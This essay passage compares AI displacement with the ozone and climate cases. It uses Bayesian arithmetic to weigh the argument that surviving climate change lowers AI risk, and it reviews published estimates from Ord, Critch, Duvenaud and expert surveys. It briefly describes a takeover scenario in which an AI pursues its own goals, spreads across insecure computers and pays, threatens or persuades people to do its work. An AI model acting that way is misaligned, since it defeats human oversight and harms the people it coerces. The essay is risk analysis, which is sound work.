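Measured by the time taken to pass binding laws, governments have responded to AI as fast as they did to the ozone hole. China and the EU both had such laws within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, restricted the cause of the damage, and no AI law yet does the same for displacement. In that respect, the AI laws are more like the 1992 climate convention, which set up a process and left the difficult cuts for later.

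Several features made the ozone problem easier to solve, and AI shares only some of them:

| | Ozone layer | Climate change | Displacement by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people measure the damage? | Yes, with instruments on the ground and in space | Yes, from temperatures and emissions | Only indirectly, from pay, jobs and surveys |
| How many actors would have to change? | A small number of chemical companies | Billions of people and most industries | A few makers of chips and leading models, but a great many users |
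| Is there a good substitute? | Yes, other chemicals at a modest cost | Increasingly, as clean energy gets cheaper | Human workers, who may be slower and cost more |

The second row gives the most reason for hope. Simons and colleagues note that training the largest models takes so much computing power, from so few suppliers, that governments could make access to it conditional on safer practices. Governments could not in this way control the companies that deploy AI agents, because those companies do not need huge training runs. A treaty like the Montreal Protocol might therefore slow the development of more capable AI, but would do less about how companies use the AI they already have.

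The biggest obstacle to a timely response is that AI has no good substitute. Manufacturers could keep selling refrigerators after they gave up ozone-destroying chemicals, but a company that gave up AI would have to hire people again and might lose its customers to a rival that kept using it.

Societies can also start late on climate change and still prevent a good deal of warming, but a late response to gradual disempowerment may not work as well. Governments wasted decades on climate, and people will suffer for it, but the delay did not take away governments' power to build solar farms or pass laws. If societies waited as long to respond to AI displacing people, they might have to start with weaker unions, fewer skilled officials and governments that no longer needed their citizens' taxes.

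Some resistance is very likely, and mild resistance has already begun. Nothing in the figures for 2025 and 2026 suggests that people have lost the power to change course. This is a good reason to think that a permanent loss of control is less likely than gradual scenarios that leave out resistance imply. However, this evidence comes from how people are responding to AI. The climate record adds little to it, because climate policy has mostly shown that people can respond late and survive.

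## Work out how far an estimate should move

The inductive version of the climate inference is that the low existential risk from climate change should lower people's estimate of the risk from diffuse AI harms. That leaves open how far the estimate should fall, which we can calculate with probability theory from a few inputs. The inputs here are illustrative, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

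### One survivable case

Suppose someone thinks that a diffuse process set off by humans has a 10% chance of being existential. This is their prior, the estimate they hold before looking at a particular case. One new case should change that estimate less if they have studied many such processes than if they are guessing.

Statisticians often represent both the estimate and its firmness with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a is the number of imaginary past cases that were existential and b is the number that were not. The estimate is a / (a + b). A Beta(1, 9) prior therefore gives an estimate of 10%, held as firmly as if it came from ten observed cases, one of them existential.

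If n more processes turn out not to be existential, they count as additions to b:

new estimate = a / (a + b + n)

Climate change counts as one case, so the estimate falls from 1/10 to 1/11, or 9.1%. Ten such cases would lower it to 1/20, or 5%. A sceptic who cites only climate change therefore lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point.

### Whether the cases share a fate

Beta(0.1, 0.9) also gives 10%, but a person with this prior holds it much less firmly, as if they had seen only one case. The same evidence then has a much larger effect:

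| | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cases | 10% | 10% |
| After one survivable case | 9.1% | 5% |
| After ten survivable cases | 5% | 0.9% |
| If the first case were existential instead | 18% | 55% |

One survivable case halves the second estimate because someone with this prior expects most diffuse processes to turn out the same way. They think there is about a 62% chance that fewer than 1 in 100 are existential and about an 8% chance that more than half are, so they can learn a lot from a single outcome about which of these is true.

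That assumption would be reasonable if one general fact decided every case. If Adams were right that people always avoid slow disasters, for example, surviving one would be good evidence about the rest. But climate change is survivable partly for reasons of its own, such as the limited supply of fossil fuel, which does nothing to stop bacteria from becoming resistant to antibiotics. The outcomes of diffuse processes are probably linked to some extent, since the same governments have to deal with all of them, but Beta(1, 9) seems closer to the truth.

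Ord might expect a larger change. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure for AI is an average over a broad range of possible chances, and that a little new evidence can change estimates of very uncertain risks the most. He thought it would not take much to shift someone's estimate by a factor of five. This is a good reason to be ready to revise an AI estimate, but the evidence still has to be about AI or something sufficiently like it.

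### Whether AI belongs with climate change

So far the arithmetic has assumed that AI belongs to the same reference class as climate change. It may not, because AI could displace the people who would have to respond. If w is the chance that AI does belong, then

estimate for AI = w × (estimate for the class) + (1 − w) × (AI's own estimate)

Suppose w is 0.3 and the estimate that applies if AI does not belong to the class stays at 10%. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, one survivable case gives a combined estimate of 0.3 × 9.1% + 0.7 × 10% = 9.7%. Ten survivable cases give 8.5%.

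This treats climate change as a single outcome, although researchers know much more about it and have estimated its risk. Ord puts it at 1 in 1,000. But even if every process in the class had exactly that risk, the estimate for AI would fall only to about 7%, and more evidence about climate change could not lower it further, because there would still be a 70% chance that the class was the wrong one.

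The sceptic would do better to argue about w, which should differ between the two kinds of diffuse harm. It should be fairly high for disinformation and other harms that leave people in charge, and low for gradual disempowerment. These are the results for several values, again with Beta(1, 9):

| Chance that AI belongs to the class | After one survivable case | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
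| 30% | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 9.3% | 6% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 5% |

The choice of w hardly matters with one case but matters a good deal with ten, so the sceptic needs both a long list of survivable processes and a good argument that AI resembles them.

### Which other cases to count

Ozone depletion is a less diffuse case than climate change because few companies made the chemicals that caused it, though millions of people used them in refrigerators and spray cans.

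Leaded petrol also did damage through millions of ordinary choices. It harmed children's brains for decades before governments phased it out, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. But nobody expected lead to end civilisation. The formula weights every case equally because it assumes each had the same unknown chance of being existential. A case that was never likely to be existential should count for much less.

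Antibiotic resistance is more diffuse than either, since it builds up from the decisions of doctors, farmers and patients, and it is still getting worse. It could make surgery and childbirth far more dangerous, but people lived without antibiotics for almost all of history, so it is another weak test.

A sceptic could easily pick ten cases. In the comments on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, one reader pointed out that smoking, poor diet and lack of exercise each kill more than 0.1% of the world's population every year, and that cars killed about 60 million people in the 20th century. Humanity has survived all of these, but they were never going to destroy it. Someone who wanted a higher estimate could be just as selective and count only processes that weakened people's ability to correct them. There may be no finished examples of those, and the estimate would then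 stay at the prior.

The same reader argued that if new technologies had a real chance of causing extinction, smaller disasters from them, killing perhaps a tenth of humanity, should be much more common. Another reader replied that some dangers would rarely cause smaller disasters, because an AI system able and willing to kill 10% of people could probably kill everyone.

That reply works for a sudden takeover but not for diffuse harm, which has to start small. People should therefore see early versions of gradual disempowerment, and perhaps they already do. But people can still reverse the loss in the early versions, so coping with those would not show that they could cope with the later ones.

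### What survivors can see

Climate change is not a finished case either, although the formula counts it as one. If Ord's 1 in 1,000 is right, this barely changes the arithmetic, because the outcome is 99.9% certain. It matters more if the climate estimate is wrong, or if it was already based on the assumption that humanity usually copes with slow problems. In the second case, the sceptic would be using that assumption to support itself.

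Finished cases have a different problem because people can only look back on disasters that left survivors. If 10% of diffuse processes caused extinction, the chance of surviving ten in a row would be about 35%, compared with about 90% if the rate were 1%. Anyone alive to count the cases would see an unbroken run whatever the rate was, so the run may favour the lower rate less than these figures suggest. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this. On the most severe correction, the run would be no evidence, and an initial estimate of 10% would not change.

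The correction applies only to outcomes that leave nobody to keep records. If an earlier process had permanently taken control away from humanity without killing everyone, people today might be writing about it, or at least living under it. So the absence of any such case is evidence, but limited evidence, because people have only recently built machines that could take over their decisions.

Ord uses a much longer record to estimate natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 500 million. He concludes that the natural risk is probably below about 1 in 2,000 per century.

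Nothing similar is possible for diffuse harms from industry, which is only about two and a half centuries old, or from AI, which is newer still. Even if industry's diffuse harms had carried a 10% existential risk per century, humanity would have had about a 77% chance of surviving until now.

### What Ord's one in ten covers

The 10% in these examples matches Ord's estimate for unaligned AI only by coincidence. His estimate would be the wrong one to use because, as he confirmed in *The Precipice Revisited*, his book focused on the scenario developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk. In that scenario, an AI system pursues its own goals and outmanoeuvres the people who try to stop it. In the interview, Ord imagined such a system spreading across insecure computers and then paying, threatening or persuading people to do its physical work.

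Ord also said he would be much less worried if AI turned out not to resemble an agent, for example if it only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into something more. Such systems would be poor at seizing power, but they could still replace workers and officials. Evidence that lowered his estimate might therefore leave the risk of gradual disempowerment unchanged.

*The Precipice* mentions a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people give AI systems more and more power. Ord lists this separately from an AI system seizing control, which he finds more plausible. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes the slow slide. The figure may cover every kind of AI catastrophe, or it may cover only a takeover, either because Ord considered the other routes negligible or because he did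 not estimate them. Some of the risk could instead be counted in his 1 in 50 estimate for "other" human-made risks, which include dystopian scenarios.

If Ord's 10% estimate is mostly about one system seizing control, it is mostly not an estimate of diffuse harm. It therefore can't be cited as evidence that diffuse harm is dangerous, and the record of diffuse processes such as climate change is no reason to lower it.

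### Published estimates for diffuse catastrophe

Very few people have published a probability for the diffuse routes alone. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch gives the clearest one, a 50% chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization. He adds a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AI systems to match people's general abilities, which leaves a 15% chance of survival. He expects the gradual process to become unstoppable most probably in the 2030s, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

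Even this figure partly reflects a risk that isn't diffuse, because it depends on the minority who Critch thinks would accept human extinction. If he is right, changing that group's minds could reduce the risk considerably, whereas changing any one actor's behaviour barely reduces a diffuse harm. The figure is also one well-informed researcher's personal judgement.

If Critch's 50% estimate were a Beta(5, 5) prior, it would also carry the weight of ten cases. If he then gave AI a 30% chance of belonging in the same class as climate change, one survivable case would lower his estimate to 48.6%. The evidence from climate change would therefore barely reduce his disagreement with someone who starts at 1%.

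David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80% in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. By "doom" he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. Gradual disempowerment is central to his argument, but the figure also covers other routes. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours gives no number. It says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and it finds them hard to separate from the risk that AI systems seek power for themselves.

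Surveys have mostly grouped all AI catastrophes together. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The researchers were not asked how the catastrophe would happen.

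The older *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) did separate the routes. It asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% of the probability between five scenarios and "other". One scenario was a gradual loss of control to systems that pursue easily measured goals. A summary reports that 75 of the 135 researchers replied and that they rated the scenarios roughly equally likely overall, although individuals disagreed strongly. If the total risk were 10% and the gradual scenario made up a sixth of it, that scenario's risk would be about 1.7%. This is only a rough illustration, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

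The most detailed recent survey is about smaller disasters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks separately, over three rounds in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts gave these chances of catastrophic harm by 2030:

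| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition to develop AI | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

Even with practical precautions, they gave every risk on the list, including loss of human agency, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These risks are much closer to diffuse harm than a takeover is. But a harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave disasters with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030. Most of those disasters would still not be existential.

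The formula in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not isolate diffuse harm either. Its last term, R, includes gradual disempowerment but would also include a sudden, bloodless takeover, while accumulative risk falls under the other term. The paper presents this split as a bookkeeping device, not an estimate.

### Common errors

People who use these numbers can easily go wrong, even when they quote them correctly:

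- They add up risks that overlap. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, which would add up to at least 180%. One disaster could count under several headings, and the survey did not ask for the chance that at least one would happen.
- They misread a share of the total as a conditional chance. Critch's 50% is not the chance of a gradual extinction if humanity survives the first advanced systems. He told a reader that the 35% and the 50% cover separate outcomes, so the conditional chance is 50/65, or about 77%.
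- They compare different outcomes over different periods. Critch's figure is for extinction by about 2050, Ord's for any existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and Duvenaud's for the loss of much of what people value by 2100. A single "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls shorthand for a best guess, hides these differences.
- They forget who was asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% before it began, ten times the median of the AI researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already.
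- They count repetition as confirmation. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, which gave a median of 10%, and 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI as the main cause. The models had probably learned from published polls and arguments, so their agreement adds little to what people had already said.
- They confuse percentages with percentage points. A fall from 10% to 9.1% reduces the risk by 9%, but it does not reduce it to 1%.
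- They take the decimals seriously. The difference between 10% and 9.7% is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs, and a person who changed their prior from 10% to 8% would move the answer more than climate change does.
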